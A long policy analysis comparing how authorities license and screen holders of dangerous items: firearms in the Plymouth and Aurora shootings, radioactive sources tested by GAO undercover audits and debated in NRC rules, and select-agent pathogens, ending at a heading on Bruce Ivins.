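On September 16, 2020, Davison attacked two teenagers in a skate park because a friend of theirs had insulted him. He climbed a steep bank to reach them, punched a boy about nine times and knocked him unconscious, then hit a girl in the face. Force policy was to seize a certificate holder's guns after any violent incident, but the investigating officer didn't seize Davison's. The officer had looked him up on the police computers but said he might not have realized that "FC" stood for firearms certificate. The force also had no system that automatically alerted the licensing unit.

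Another police official had downgraded Davison's offense and sent him to Pathfinder, a scheme that lets offenders avoid court if they complete a program. The licensing unit learned of the offense on November 30, when his Pathfinder keyworker wrote to ask whether a man with a violent offense and anger problems should have a shotgun certificate. The enquiry officer from 2017 collected the gun and certificate on December 7.

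This worked as a suspension, and it removed the danger for as long as it lasted. What came next was a review of whether to revoke, and the same officer carried it out. He told the IOPC how he had moved the risk down the scale:

1. He started at high, because of the violence.
2. When he seized the gun he lowered the rating to medium. More than two months had passed, the police had heard nothing further of Davison, and Davison had had the gun all that time without using it.
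3. In July 2021 he started from medium and lowered the rating to low, because Davison had finished the Pathfinder program and the keyworker had no concerns.

Davison had kept the gun through the autumn only because nobody had told the licensing unit about the assault. The officer counted that delay as evidence that Davison was safe, and did not watch the video of the attack, speak to the detective or contact the doctor. Davison's health records would have shown that his mother had reported in May 2021 that his mental health was getting worse and that he was harming himself.

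The low rating also meant that no manager reviewed the officer's work, although national guidance required a manager to decide any case in which the police kept a certificate in force after a violent incident. The officer thought he was only making a recommendation, but low-risk files went straight to the administrative staff, who treated his recommendation as a decision and returned the gun on July 9. The IOPC concluded that, in essence, nobody had made the decision. On August 12, Davison killed his mother and four other people, including a three-year-old girl, and then himself.

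### Judgment, training and culture

The jury found a "seriously unsafe culture" of granting certificates by default and returning them by default after review. Officers from Durham, who examined the unit after the shootings, found many other questionable decisions. None of the unit's 17 enquiry officers had completed all the training listed for the job. Managers believed that a supervisor checked one in five low-risk applications, but he said he sampled only renewals.

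Responsibility extended beyond one police force. The jury blamed the government and the national police college for failing to act on a 1996 recommendation to train enquiry officers, made after the school shooting at Dunblane in Scotland. According to 3PB's summary, the coroner identified further warnings about training in 2002, 2013, 2015 and 2019.

The Independent's *Keyham families demand firearms law changes after 'catastrophic failures'* reports that the chief constable, Will Kerr, apologized but argued that clearer national guidance might have changed the local decisions. That is a fair defense of granting the license but a poor defense of returning the gun, because the guidance in force already classed the case as high risk and required a manager to decide it. The IOPC thought that recognizing the danger in 2021 took only common sense, not specialist knowledge.

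The second decision should also have been easier. In 2017 the police had to guess how a teenager with a troubled school record would behave as an adult, but by 2021 they had a video of how he actually behaved. The main argument for checking license holders again is that such evidence can appear after they get a license, but the check has to start from the new facts. The officer looked for reasons to end the suspension. If the officer had treated the return as a new application, Davison would have had to show that he was safe.

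### Aurora: a correct decision and no gun

Since 1968, Illinois has required residents to hold a Firearm Owner's Identification (FOID) card to buy or possess guns or ammunition. The Illinois State Police must issue a card to anyone who meets the legal criteria, which exclude people with felony convictions, so most decisions depend on records and involve little judgment.

Martin had a 1995 felony conviction in Mississippi for aggravated assault. Illinois's background check missed it, and he received a gun owner's card in January 2014. A second check also missed it, and he bought a Smith & Wesson handgun that March. He then applied for a license to carry a concealed gun and submitted his fingerprints, which Illinois does not require but which speeds up the application. The fingerprints matched the Mississippi record, and that spring the state police refused the carry license and revoked his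 card. The 2014 dates come from Aurora's police chief and the Illinois State Police, who gave them in the days after the shooting.

The state ran its best check, fingerprinting, only after he had the gun. If it had taken fingerprints for the card itself, it would probably have stopped the purchase.

Anyone whose card is revoked in Illinois must surrender it to the local police within 48 hours and complete a Firearm Disposition Record, a form stating where their guns are or who has taken them. Failing to do so is a misdemeanor, and the police may ask a judge for a warrant to search for the card and the guns. The law therefore relied first on a man whom the state had just declared unfit to own a gun, and then on local police who had the power to act but no duty to do so.

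Martin kept the gun for almost five years. On February 15, 2019, he opened fire during a meeting at which his employer, the Henry Pratt Company, was dismissing him. He killed five coworkers and wounded a sixth coworker and five police officers before police killed him.

His case was not unusual. In May 2019 the *Chicago Tribune* reported that about 34,000 people in Illinois had lost their cards since 2015, and that in 78 percent of cases the authorities had no record of what had happened to any guns. Some of those people presumably owned no gun, since a person can hold a card without owning one, but the state could not tell which ones.

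The failures in the two cases are almost opposites. In Plymouth, an official went to the house and took the gun, but the authorities wrongly decided to return it. In Illinois, the authorities rightly revoked the license but only sent a letter, and no one went to collect the gun.

### What changed in Illinois

A law that Governor J. B. Pritzker signed in August 2021 addressed recovery directly by setting up a task force, funding the enforcement of revocations, and creating a portal where police can look up people who have lost their cards. It also extended background checks to private sales. Legislators had considered requiring card applicants to submit fingerprints, but instead made this voluntary and offered easier renewal to those who did. An applicant hiding an old conviction has good reason to decline, although Martin submitted his fingerprints.

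The same failure happened again. In July 2023 prosecutors charged a Chicago man with shooting and killing his wife, Karina Gonzalez, and their teenage daughter. Gonzalez had obtained a protective order against him and the state had revoked his card, but the police had not taken his gun. Karina's Law, which Pritzker signed in February 2025, lets a judge issue a search warrant along with certain protective orders and gives police 96 hours to carry it out. In those cases, the law requires action that was previously optional. It doesn't cover someone in Martin's position, who loses a card over an old conviction.

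### What changed in England and Wales

Devon and Cornwall Police (2023) told the coroner that, within days of the Plymouth shootings, the Home Secretary wrote to every chief constable asking them to urgently review guns that police had taken and then returned. In November 2021 the government issued guidance that police must by law take into account. Forces may now issue a certificate only after a doctor has confirmed whether the applicant has any relevant medical history, and can no longer assume there is none if the doctor doesn't reply. The national course for enquiry officers is also finally available, and Bedfordshire Police have booked all of their enquiry officers onto it.

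Devon and Cornwall Police, which polices Plymouth, put £4 million into its licensing unit. In 2023 the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, reported in *Devon and Cornwall Police has made significant progress on firearms licensing* that the unit had made progress but still had more to do.

Nationally, refusals and revocations in the years to March 2024 and March 2025 were at their highest since comparable records began in 2007. The Home Office thinks its guidance may be part of the reason. The criminologist Peter Squires, whom Care quotes in *Fewer firearms licences revoked in London*, says that police now feel they have a "green light" to be more restrictive. The figures show that police are stricter, but not whether they are better at identifying dangerous people, since revoking certificates at random would also raise the numbers.

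Inspections are a better guide, and their findings are discouraging. In January 2026 HMICFRS reported that firearms licensing in Bedfordshire, Cambridgeshire and Hertfordshire was not keeping the public safe. In August it published a national inspection, which covered six licensing units and 377 case files, according to the National Gamekeepers' Organisation. Lee Freeman, the inspector in charge, called the system "not fit for purpose" in *It's time to end the postcode lottery of firearms licensing* (2026). He found that forces, and even staff within one force, applied the same rules differently. He wants one national authority to replace the 38 separate units and recommends an in-person medical assessment for every applicant.

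Backlogs are also undermining the five-year renewal. When a force cannot process a renewal before the certificate expires, it can issue a temporary permit, which lets the holder keep the guns while the check is unfinished. The number of these permits rose by 83 percent over five quarters, and licensing performance fell for the fourth consecutive quarter, according to police chiefs' data in ShootingUK's *NPCC firearms licensing Q1 stats* (2026).

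### Objections from gun owners

British shooting organizations mostly accept the criticism of the police. BASC has long wanted a single authority, because applicants with similar records wait longer or face different questions depending on where they live. They dispute the new restrictions, above all the proposal to bring the rules for shotguns into line with those for rifles. The IOPC recommended this change after the Plymouth shooting, and Freeman repeated the recommendation in 2026.

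The British Shooting Sports Council's *BSSC response to the HMICFRS report* (2026) argues for fixing the administration first, since bad administration does not prove that the law is bad. The Plymouth evidence largely supports the council. The police already had enough discretion to refuse Davison a certificate and to revoke it, and their own rules favored doing so, but they used their discretion in his favor. Giving the same untrained staff wider discretion would have changed little. A stricter test of his reason for wanting a shotgun might not have stopped him either, because he said he had taken clay-shooting lessons and his uncle had shot with him.

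Supporters of aligning the shotgun and rifle rules argue that shotguns kill as surely as rifles, so there is no safety reason to examine their owners less closely. Freeman counts at least 39 people murdered with legally held guns in the ten years to March 2025. The Gun Control Network (2026), a campaign group, says that women who are shot dead are usually killed with a legal gun. In ShootingUK's *Shotgun licensing consultation 'in due course'* (2026), Bill Harriman of BASC says the inspectorate's case for alignment lacks evidence. He may be right on that narrow point, because the 39 murders show that screening misses some dangerous people, but not that the shotgun rules are the reason.

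Such small numbers also support the owners' argument about proportion. Police revoke about 2,000 certificates a year, while there are about four murders a year with legal guns, so almost no one who loses a certificate would have killed anyone. A gamekeeper or farmer who loses a certificate can also lose their livelihood. Rural campaigners warn of "carnage" in the licensing system if the shotgun changes go ahead, according to FarmingUK's *Shotgun licensing shake-up could 'cause carnage', rural group warns* (2026). Renewals are already late, and more checks on every shotgun owner could well take staff away from the few urgent cases.

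Continuous checks give certificate holders who fear losing their guns a reason to avoid the doctor. Since September 29, 2026, holders have had to report new medical diagnoses and online doctor's appointments to the police, according to ShootingUK's *Firearms rules 2026* (2026). Like the Illinois form, this rule depends on the holder's honesty. A marker on the holder's medical record relies less on honesty because it prompts the doctor to warn the police. Davison's surgery never added one because the police did not tell it that he had received a certificate.

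Illinois gun-rights advocates said after Aurora that the state already had the power to disarm Martin and had failed to use it. They were right, and that is a reason to spend money on recovering guns before adding new grounds for revocation. They also complained that people who lost their cards by mistake waited too long for an appeal, and the 2021 law created a review board to hear those cases. Fast appeals matter more once the police collect the guns, because owners whose cards were wrongly revoked can no longer keep their guns by ignoring a letter, as Martin did.

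## Radioactive-materials licenses and undercover tests of them

Investigators found the weaknesses in Plymouth and Aurora only after people had died, but American auditors have looked in advance for weaknesses in the licensing of radioactive materials. For audits published in 2007, 2016 and 2022, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, had staff pose as businesses and try to obtain licenses or materials they had no right to. Some attempts succeeded in each audit. The main fear behind the tests is a dirty bomb, which uses conventional explosives to scatter radioactive material.

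Hospitals use radioactive materials to treat cancer, manufacturers use them to sterilize medical instruments, and engineers use them to check metal welds for flaws. Most of this material comes as a sealed source, a metal capsule usually no larger than a fingernail.

### How a business gets a license

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal regulator, but states do most of the licensing. A state becomes an Agreement State by signing an agreement with the NRC to take over the regulation of most radioactive materials within its borders. Its program must protect the public adequately and be compatible with federal rules. The NRC reviews state programs and can take its authority back. Indiana became the 41st Agreement State in September 2026, according to Newsroom America.

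NRC chairman Ho Nieh said at the *Meeting with the Organization of Agreement States* (2026) that the states now oversee nearly 15,000 licenses, about 90 percent of the total. Sarah Sanderlin, who chairs that organization, said states are short of staff, training, expertise and money. Some state employees handle applications and inspections for other states as contractors in their off hours, which she doubted could last.

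Low-risk devices, such as many industrial gauges and tritium exit signs, come under a general license, so the buyer needs no individual approval. Owners of some of these devices must register them every year. Most other users need a specific license. The applicant pays a fee and names a trained radiation safety officer, who is responsible for day-to-day safety. In 2023, the fee for an NRC license for well logging (lowering a radioactive source into a borehole to study the rock) was $4,800, according to the NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*.

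If the regulator does not already know the applicant, an official must visit the premises before granting the license. The official asks about the business, the building, the radiation safety arrangements and the qualifications of the staff. The license states which materials the holder may have and the largest quantity allowed, called the possession limit.

After that, the regulator inspects the license holder. The NRC has long set the interval by type of use, from about a year for industrial radiography, which uses a radioactive source to produce images of welds, to about five years for portable gauges. Regulators can fine a holder who breaks the license's conditions, or suspend or revoke the license. The law firm Morgan Lewis counts 71 of the NRC's more serious enforcement actions in 2025 and 73 in 2024, but these figures cover everyone the agency regulates, including nuclear power plants.

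### The duties that begin at category 2

The International Atomic Energy Agency ranks radioactive sources in five categories. The NRC explains each category by describing what would happen to someone who held an unshielded source or kept it nearby.

| Category | Harm to a person close to the unshielded source | Extra security duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permanent injury likely after a few minutes; could kill within an hour | Yes |
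| 2 | Permanent injury possible after minutes to hours; could kill within hours to days | Yes |
| 3 | Permanent injury possible after several hours; unlikely to kill even after days to weeks | No |
| 4 and 5 | Permanent injury unlikely | No |

Every licensee must control its material, account for it and report any loss or theft. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC added much stricter requirements for category 1 and 2 quantities, now in Part 37 of its regulations. About 960 licensees hold such quantities, some 260 in category 1 and 700 in category 2, according to the NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026).

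One of these duties is to check the staff. Before getting unescorted access to the material, a person must give fingerprints and pass a criminal-records check and a background investigation. A "reviewing official" appointed by the licensee decides whether to grant access. This is quite unlike a gun license, because the government screens the organization and leaves it to screen the people.

Holders must also report each source to the National Source Tracking System, a federal registry that tracks it from manufacture to disposal. Before transferring a category 1 or 2 quantity, the sender must confirm the recipient's license with the regulator, directly or through the online License Verification System. The check can cover the license and the stock the recipient already holds. It applies to about 11,000 transfers a year.

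Sellers of category 3 sources do not have to use the verification system and may instead rely on a copy of the buyer's license. The tracking system does not include category 3 sources.

### Three audits

GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2007) describes an undercover test of how regulators screen license applicants. Investigators applied in the name of a fictitious company, and the NRC gave it a genuine license without visiting. They then altered the license to make it appear to allow unlimited purchases. Two suppliers accepted it and offered to ship machines that together held a category 3 quantity of radioactive material. The investigators also applied to an Agreement State but withdrew when officials said they would visit the office first, as they did for every application. The NRC suspended its licensing program while it worked out what to correct. In June 2007 it gave its examiners new criteria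 for deciding when to visit or meet an applicant.

GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) describes an undercover test of the visits that regulators make before granting a license. In 2015, investigators set up three fictitious companies and rented empty premises for each. Each company applied for a license for one category 3 source just below the category 2 threshold. The NRC and one state did not grant licenses after their visits. An official from another state accepted the company's assurances and handed over the license at the end of the visit. The investigators used that license and an altered copy to get commitments from two sellers to supply one source each. Together, the two sources would have made a category 2 quantity. The investigators stopped before receiving any material.

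The two refusals are good evidence that visits stop careless impostors, but weaker evidence that they stop careful ones. GAO had not tried to make the premises look like a working business. According to the NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*, the officials objected to inadequate safety facilities and incomplete applications, which they could have done without realizing that the company was fake.

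The state that had granted the license revoked it and warned the sellers. In its own analysis, the state found that the reviewer had not followed all of its procedures. The NRC retrained reviewers and told the Agreement States to stop presuming that applicants act in good faith. In 2019 it revised its guidance to add questions about security and to require an in-person visit to every unknown applicant, including those who want category 3 sources. GAO eventually accepted that this satisfied one of its three recommendations.

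For GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), investigators used shell companies and forged licenses, rather than applying for a real one, to test whether sellers would notice. Two sellers in the United States accepted the forgeries and shipped category 3 quantities of radioactive material, which GAO paid for and then refused on delivery. A third order failed because someone recognized the license as fraudulent. The NRC reminded licensees of the existing rules on checking a buyer's license and pointed to a rule it was already drafting.

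| Audit | Control tested | Result | What the regulator changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Screening of applicants | One of two applications succeeded | Criteria for deciding when to visit |
| 2016 | The pre-licensing visit | One of three applications succeeded | Retraining; from 2019, a visit to every unknown applicant |
| 2022 | The seller's check of the license | Two of three orders succeeded | Reminders to licensees |

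Sellers did worse than the table suggests, because the two earlier audits also tested them with altered licenses. Across all three audits, sellers accepted an altered or forged license in five of six attempts. When officials insisted on a visit, the visit or its announcement ended three of four applications. GAO made too few attempts to give a reliable failure rate, and it did not choose its targets at random. But the difference makes sense, because a visiting official can see the applicant's premises, while a seller sees only a copy of a license supplied by the buyer and could lose a sale by questioning it.

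### Unverified licenses and uncounted totals

Two gaps in the rules explain most of what the auditors achieved. In 2022 they exploited the fact that a seller of category 3 material does not have to check with the issuing authority that the buyer's license is real. Sellers of category 1 or 2 quantities do have to check, and a forged license would fail because the regulator would have no record of it. In 2008, after the first audit, the NRC considered replacing paper licenses but decided that converting some 20,000 of them would be impractical and too expensive.

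The other gap is that a buyer can exceed a threshold by combining smaller orders. Suppose the heavier duties begin at 100 units of some material. A buyer who orders 60 units from each of two sellers has 120, but each seller sees an order below the threshold. The heavier duties legally apply to the combined stock if the buyer keeps it together, but the regulator may not know that the stock exists, because nobody reports category 3 purchases to the tracking system.

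Checking a license with the issuer would close only part of this gap. It would expose an altered license, such as the one the auditors used for their second order in 2015. It might not reveal that a buyer with a valid license had already bought up to the limit elsewhere, because the issuer knows what the license allows but not what the holder has bought. Detecting that requires a running total of purchases. The European rules on explosives precursors require each seller to write the amount sold on the buyer's license, while the NRC keeps the total electronically for categories 1 and 2.

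In 2016, GAO recommended that the NRC add category 3 sources to the tracking system and, in the meantime, require sellers to confirm category 3 licenses with the regulator.

### The tied vote of March 2024

The Commission took more than five years to order a rule. In December 2021 it told its staff to write one, in a memorandum by its secretary (Vietti-Cook 2021, *Staff Requirements*). The Commission declined to add category 3 sources to the tracking system, so the rule could deal with forged licenses but would leave the totals largely uncounted.

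After the 2022 audit, Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee wrote to the NRC's chairman asking for immediate steps to strengthen verification. According to HSToday, agency officials told GAO that they had the power to impose binding security requirements quickly by order but planned nothing beyond the rulemaking.

The staff's draft reached the commissioners in December 2022. Dorman (2022), in *Proposed Rule*, set out its main parts as the NRC's senior staff official:

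- A seller would have to confirm a buyer's category 3 license with the issuing authority or through the online system, no more than seven days before the transfer.
- An applicant would have to demonstrate, for example by installing safety and security equipment, that it would use the material for the stated purpose.
- Manufacturers could no longer supply devices containing category 3 quantities to holders of general licenses. Existing owners could keep theirs.

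The ban on new general licenses followed from the seller's duty to verify a buyer's license, because a general licensee has no individual license to check.

Dorman put the net cost at about $23.1 million. The staff could not quantify the benefit but recommended the rule because it would stop people without valid licenses from receiving category 3 material.

The four commissioners who voted on the draft rule split evenly. The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2024) shows that Christopher Hanson, the chairman, and Bradley Crowell approved it, while David Wright and Annie Caputo approved only minor parts. On March 8, 2024, the Commission said it was "unable to reach a decision", and the staff dropped the rule the following month, according to a Federal Register notice. Even the changes that all four supported, such as deleting an obsolete way of checking a license, were dropped too.

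In *Rulemaking Issue Notation Vote Response Sheet*, Crowell argued for the rule because it addressed existing vulnerabilities, including those that GAO had found in 2016 and 2022. But he agreed with the staff that current owners of category 3 devices under general licenses should not have to apply for specific licenses, because there were few such devices and the owners already registered each year.

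Wright (2024) objected in *Rulemaking Issue Notation Vote Response Sheet* that the burden on thousands of licensees would bring no safety benefit. He quoted the staff's view that the existing rules gave reasonable assurance of adequate protection, and saw no evidence of a threat, vulnerability or consequence that would justify additional requirements.

Caputo made the fullest argument against the rule in *Comments of Commissioner Caputo on SECY-22-0112*. She defended a graded approach, in which security increases with danger. A task force from 14 federal agencies and a state organization had judged that the stricter requirements should begin at category 2, and a 2017 NRC assessment had found no significant change in the threat since 1975. More than 4,000 licensees would have to comply with the rule, and no one had quantified its benefit. Licensees had reported only one event involving a category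 3 source between January 2017 and February 2024. She thought the audits had found isolated failures to apply the existing rules, not a fault in the rules.

That last point fits the 2016 audit, in which a reviewer ignored his state's procedures, but not the 2022 audit. The sellers in 2022 had no duty to check with the issuer, so better compliance with the existing rules might well have changed nothing. Wright's statement that there was no evidence of vulnerability is also hard to accept, because investigators had twice bought the material. The low number of reported events is only modestly reassuring, since a seller fooled by a forged license wouldn't know there was anything to report.

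The two sides are more evenly matched on consequences. The international categories are based on the injury a source could cause to someone close to it, and by that measure category 3 is much less dangerous than category 2. GAO counts the cost of contamination, and estimates that a dirty bomb with a category 3 quantity could cause billions of dollars in socioeconomic damage even if the radiation killed nobody. If the damage were $2 billion, a rule that cost $23.1 million would pay for itself by lowering the chance of such an attack by about 1.2 percentage points over the period the costs cover. If the damage were $10 billion, about 0.2 points would be enough. Someone who thinks the chance of an attack is far below these figures can reasonably reject the rule, as Caputo did, but that argument depends on the estimated chance of an attack, not on whether a vulnerability exists.

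In March 2026, GAO still listed both of its 2022 recommendations as open. It had recommended that the NRC immediately require sellers to verify category 3 licenses and that it make licenses harder to forge. GAO's 2016 recommendations on verification and tracking were also open. The NRC had planned to test features such as QR codes on licenses by the end of fiscal year 2025, but it postponed the work and now expects to finish in early 2027.

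### Proposals to relax the duties

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which requires the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. On April 9, 2026, the NRC proposed reducing the duties that Part 37 imposes for categories 1 and 2. It estimated that this would save $111.7 million over ten years before discounting, or roughly $11,600 a year for each licensee.

| Proposed change | Estimated savings over ten years |
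|---|---|
| Refresher training in security every three years, not every year | $70.9 million |
| No weekly check that category 2 material is still there | $32.1 million |
| No new background investigation of staff every ten years | $5.4 million |
| No required program to maintain and test alarms | $1.7 million |
| Coordination with local police every three years, not every year | $1.2 million |
| Removing the ignition key counts as disabling a vehicle that carries a source | $0.5 million |
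| No certificates sent to the regulator about reviewing officials | $0.02 million |

Licensees would also no longer have to maintain continuous and backup communications for security. The NRC gave no separate estimate for this change. Certain major changes at a site would still require earlier training and coordination with the police.

The NRC argues that, in general, these duties repeat a broader one. Licensees must already detect, assess and respond to any unauthorized removal of material, and the NRC reasons that they cannot do this with broken alarms. It also says that staff who use a source every day will notice if it is gone. It adds that no reinvestigation since the requirement began in 2013 has led a licensee to withdraw anyone's access, and that licensees must in any case remove people who no longer qualify. It also notes that most modern vehicles will not start without their own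 electronic key.

The point about vehicles is convincing for newer models. The argument about weekly checks is less convincing because it undercuts the estimated savings. The present rule already accepts use of the source as proof that it is there, so a company that uses its source daily spends little time on the check. The NRC's estimate of $32.1 million in savings assumes that a manager at each of 700 licensees spends an hour on it every week. If the check takes that long anywhere, it is probably where sources sit in storage, and a theft there could go unnoticed for longer without it.

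The record on reinvestigations is also short. Reinvestigations are due every ten years, so someone a licensee first investigated in 2013 was not due for another until 2023, and many employees have been through the process only once. A licensee must withdraw access from an employee who becomes dangerous, but it can do so only if it learns of the danger. Employers have less information than the police, and in Plymouth even the police took more than two months to pass evidence in their own files to the licensing unit.

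Some objectors would save money under the changes. The American College of Radiology (2026), whose members work in hospitals that hold these sources, wants to keep annual training because staff turn over, and does not find it overly burdensome. It also wants to keep a narrower duty to test alarms, following the manufacturer's advice or a national standard. It supports dropping the weekly check and meeting the police less often, since hospital devices are large, well guarded and in frequent use. Its support for these cuts makes its objections more credible. Keeping annual training would remove almost two-thirds of the projected savings, and the NRC estimates that keeping alarm tests would cost each licensee about $176 a year.

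The Breakthrough Institute's *Right-Sizing Nuclear Materials Security* supports most of the relaxation, including an end to the alarm-testing program. Unlike the radiologists, it would keep yearly coordination and training with the police, because local responders have to know what they may face before an emergency. It notes that firefighters and ambulance crews would also be involved. It would also keep a simpler form of backup communications, and have inspectors sample staff records at random if the ten-year reinvestigations end. ASTRO (2026), the professional society of radiation oncologists, welcomed flexibility but not at the expense of safety.

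Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists is a harsher critic. In *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, Lyman (2026) argues that the agency is undoing the protections it adopted after the 2001 attacks. Most of his evidence concerns nuclear power plants, but he also reports that the NRC has eliminated its Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response. This was one of the two offices that licensing staff were supposed to notify, under NRC procedures, about a suspected fake applicant. Another part of the agency may have taken over handling those notifications.

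The accounting in both 2024 and 2026 is biased against security requirements. The verification rule had a cost of $23.1 million and a benefit that nobody could quantify, which Caputo held against it. The 2026 proposal would save $111.7 million, and the NRC assigns no cost to any loss of security because it expects none. An attack that does not happen is harder to price than hours of training, so an agency that counts only what it can price will tend to reject new security duties and remove old ones, whether or not they work.

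A separate proposal of May 18, 2026, would change who needs an individual license. The NRC (2026) proposes "standard general licenses" to remove what it calls anti-competitive barriers. Morgan Lewis' *Material Changes NRC Proposes Overhaul of Byproduct Materials Regulations* (2026) explains that there would be five, each for a particular technology, and that businesses, hospitals, universities and government agencies could use them without applying. The failed 2022 draft would have done the opposite for some devices, moving them from general to specific licenses so that sellers had a license to verify.

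Neither proposal is in force. The comment period closed on May 11, 2026, for the Part 37 changes and on July 2 for the standard general licenses. In March the NRC planned to publish the final Part 37 rule on November 26, 2026, but by September Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gave March 31, 2027, as the new date for both rules.

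## Registration of dangerous pathogens in the United States

The Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run jointly, covers the microbes that cause anthrax, plague and Ebola, toxins such as ricin, and dozens of other select agents. Registration with the program is in effect a license. The federal government approves the laboratory, and the FBI also checks every person who will have access, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission leaves the organizations it licenses to screen their own staff.

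### From transfers to possession

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with training in microbiology and ties to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a company that supplies microbes to laboratories. According to *Pathogen Security* (Morse 2015), he faxed false information on forged letterhead to make his home look like a laboratory, and the company shipped the vials. He then telephoned to complain about the wait, and his account of his planned experiments made the staff suspicious. They alerted the CDC, and police found the vials, still unopened, in the glove compartment of his car. No law prohibited him from having the bacteria, so he pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

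Congress responded in April 1996 by ordering the health department to list the most dangerous agents and control their transfer. From April 1997, anyone who shipped or received one of the 42 listed agents had to register with CDC. A laboratory that already had a listed agent could keep it without reporting it, as long as the laboratory did not ship or receive any.

That gap hampered the FBI in the fall of 2001, after someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to news organizations and members of Congress. The letters infected 22 people and killed five of them. The FBI asked CDC which laboratories held the Ames strain, the one in the letters. CDC's list was probably incomplete because it included only laboratories that had transferred the bacteria since 1997.

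Two laws then extended control from transfer to possession. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 made it a crime to possess a biological agent without a peaceful purpose and barred "restricted persons" from select agents altogether. The Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of June 2002 required everyone who possesses, uses or transfers a select agent to register, and authorized inspections. It also covered agents that cause disease in animals and crops. By 2015 the select agent list had 65 entries.

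### What a laboratory and its staff must do

A laboratory's application lists the agents it wants, the rooms it will use and the scientists in charge. Working with an unlisted agent or in an unlisted room is a serious violation. The laboratory also appoints a responsible official, who answers for compliance and must ensure that the laboratory inspects itself every year. The program must approve each transfer of an agent to another laboratory in advance.

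The laboratory decides which of its people have a legitimate need for access. Each of them then goes through a security risk assessment, which NSABB's *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) describes in detail. NSABB, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, advises the federal government. The applicant gives fingerprints and answers questions about criminal record, drug use, mental health and military discharge. The FBI searches federal databases, and CDC or the Department of Agriculture grants or denies access on the result. The PATRIOT Act excludes anyone who

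- is under indictment for, or has been convicted of, a crime punishable by more than a year in prison;
- is a fugitive from justice;
- uses illegal drugs;
- is in the United States unlawfully;
- has been committed to a mental institution or judged a "mental defective" by a court or other authority;
- is a citizen of a country that the government says supports terrorism, unless they are a permanent US resident; or
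- has a dishonorable discharge from the armed forces.

The 2002 law added anyone whom a federal law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of committing a terrorist crime, being knowingly involved with a terrorist or violent organization, or being an agent of a foreign power. Unlike most of the older categories, these are based on suspicion rather than on records that an applicant can check and dispute.

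The FBI's check resembles a must-issue gun license, because it compares the applicant with a closed list of disqualifying criteria. A disqualifying conviction excludes a person for life. But passing the check doesn't guarantee access, because the responsible official and the two agencies can deny, limit or revoke it at any time if they think it appropriate.

In 2009 an approval lasted five years, but the FBI also checked approved people between renewals. It had begun to compare their names with selected databases about every six months. It also received an automatic notice if police arrested and fingerprinted one of them, an alert that the firearms licensing unit in Plymouth did not have.

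The rules originally imposed the same controls on every select agent. In July 2010 President Obama ordered stricter security for the agents with the greatest potential to cause mass casualties or economic devastation, and officials designated 13 of them "Tier 1". A laboratory that holds a Tier 1 agent must put three physical barriers around it, install an intrusion alarm, screen visitors and brief staff every year on how to spot a dangerous colleague. It must also assess whether each person is suitable before giving them access, and keep assessing them afterward.

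Officials find it easier to add an agent to Tier 1 than to remove one. *Trimming tiers* reports that they have changed the tier only twice, adding an anthrax-like bacterium in 2017 and Nipah virus in 2024, and have published no criteria for removing agents. Fear of blame may be part of the reason.

A registered laboratory needs separate approval for "restricted experiments", such as making a select agent resistant to a drug that doctors use against it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Restricted Experiments* counted four reported violations, two of which led to civil penalties ranging from $40,000 to $1 million. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who wants tighter control, calls the review requirement a "small bright spot" in pathogen research that is otherwise almost unregulated.

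### The figures for 2024 and 2025

The Federal Select Agent Program published its annual report for 2024 in September 2025.

| Measure | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Registered entities (laboratories and their parent organizations) | 230 |
| Inspections | 196 |
| People with active clearances | 8,902 |
| People denied access | 18 |
| Registrations suspended or revoked | 0 |
| Entities under a corrective action plan | 2 |
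| Security matters passed to the FBI | 14 |
| Reports of theft | 0 |
| Reports of loss | 9 |
| Reports of release | 273 |

Just over half of the entities held a Tier 1 agent. Eight of the nine reported losses were record-keeping errors, and the laboratory recovered the material in the ninth case. A "release" here includes a possible exposure inside the laboratory, and none of the 273 releases caused illness, death or spread to the surroundings.

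The Federal Select Agent Program (2026) sent laboratories 164 final reports after inspections in 2025, 88 percent of them within its target of 30 business days, although a lapse in federal funding restricted its work for 43 days. It found two problems serious enough to demand immediate action.

At the end of 2012, the program covered more than 400 facilities and 13,171 people, according to Morse. The number of cleared people has since fallen by about a third. Some laboratories may have given up select agents because of the rules, but changes in the list of agents or in research funding could also have caused the decline.

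### What so few denials can show

The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) reports that officials had rejected 192 of the 31,349 applications processed up to then, or 0.6 percent. Dividing the 18 denials by the 8,902 clearances would not give a refusal rate, because many of those people got their approval in earlier years. British police refuse new shotgun applicants more than ten times as often as U.S. officials rejected these applications.

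NSABB took the low rate as a sign that laboratories weed out unsuitable people before sending their names to the FBI, or that the prospect of the check deters them. Both explanations are plausible, since applicants already have a job or a place in graduate school, and someone with a felony conviction can see from the list that they are disqualified and not apply. But a check that was too lenient would also produce few denials. The National Research Council concluded that nobody can infer from the rejection rate that the process is flawed without knowing how many dangerous people apply, and the same reasoning rules out inferring that it works.

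A denial also shows only that the person matched a category on the list. The numbers in the annual report could have been the same even if one of the 8,902 people with clearances in 2024 had been planning a theft.

Of the 192 people rejected, 58 appealed and 22 won. An appeal could correct only errors of fact, so officials had the facts wrong in at least one in nine rejections. The National Research Council recommended that appeals also consider circumstances, such as how long ago an offense took place, as appeals over federal security clearances already do.

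### Bruce Ivins

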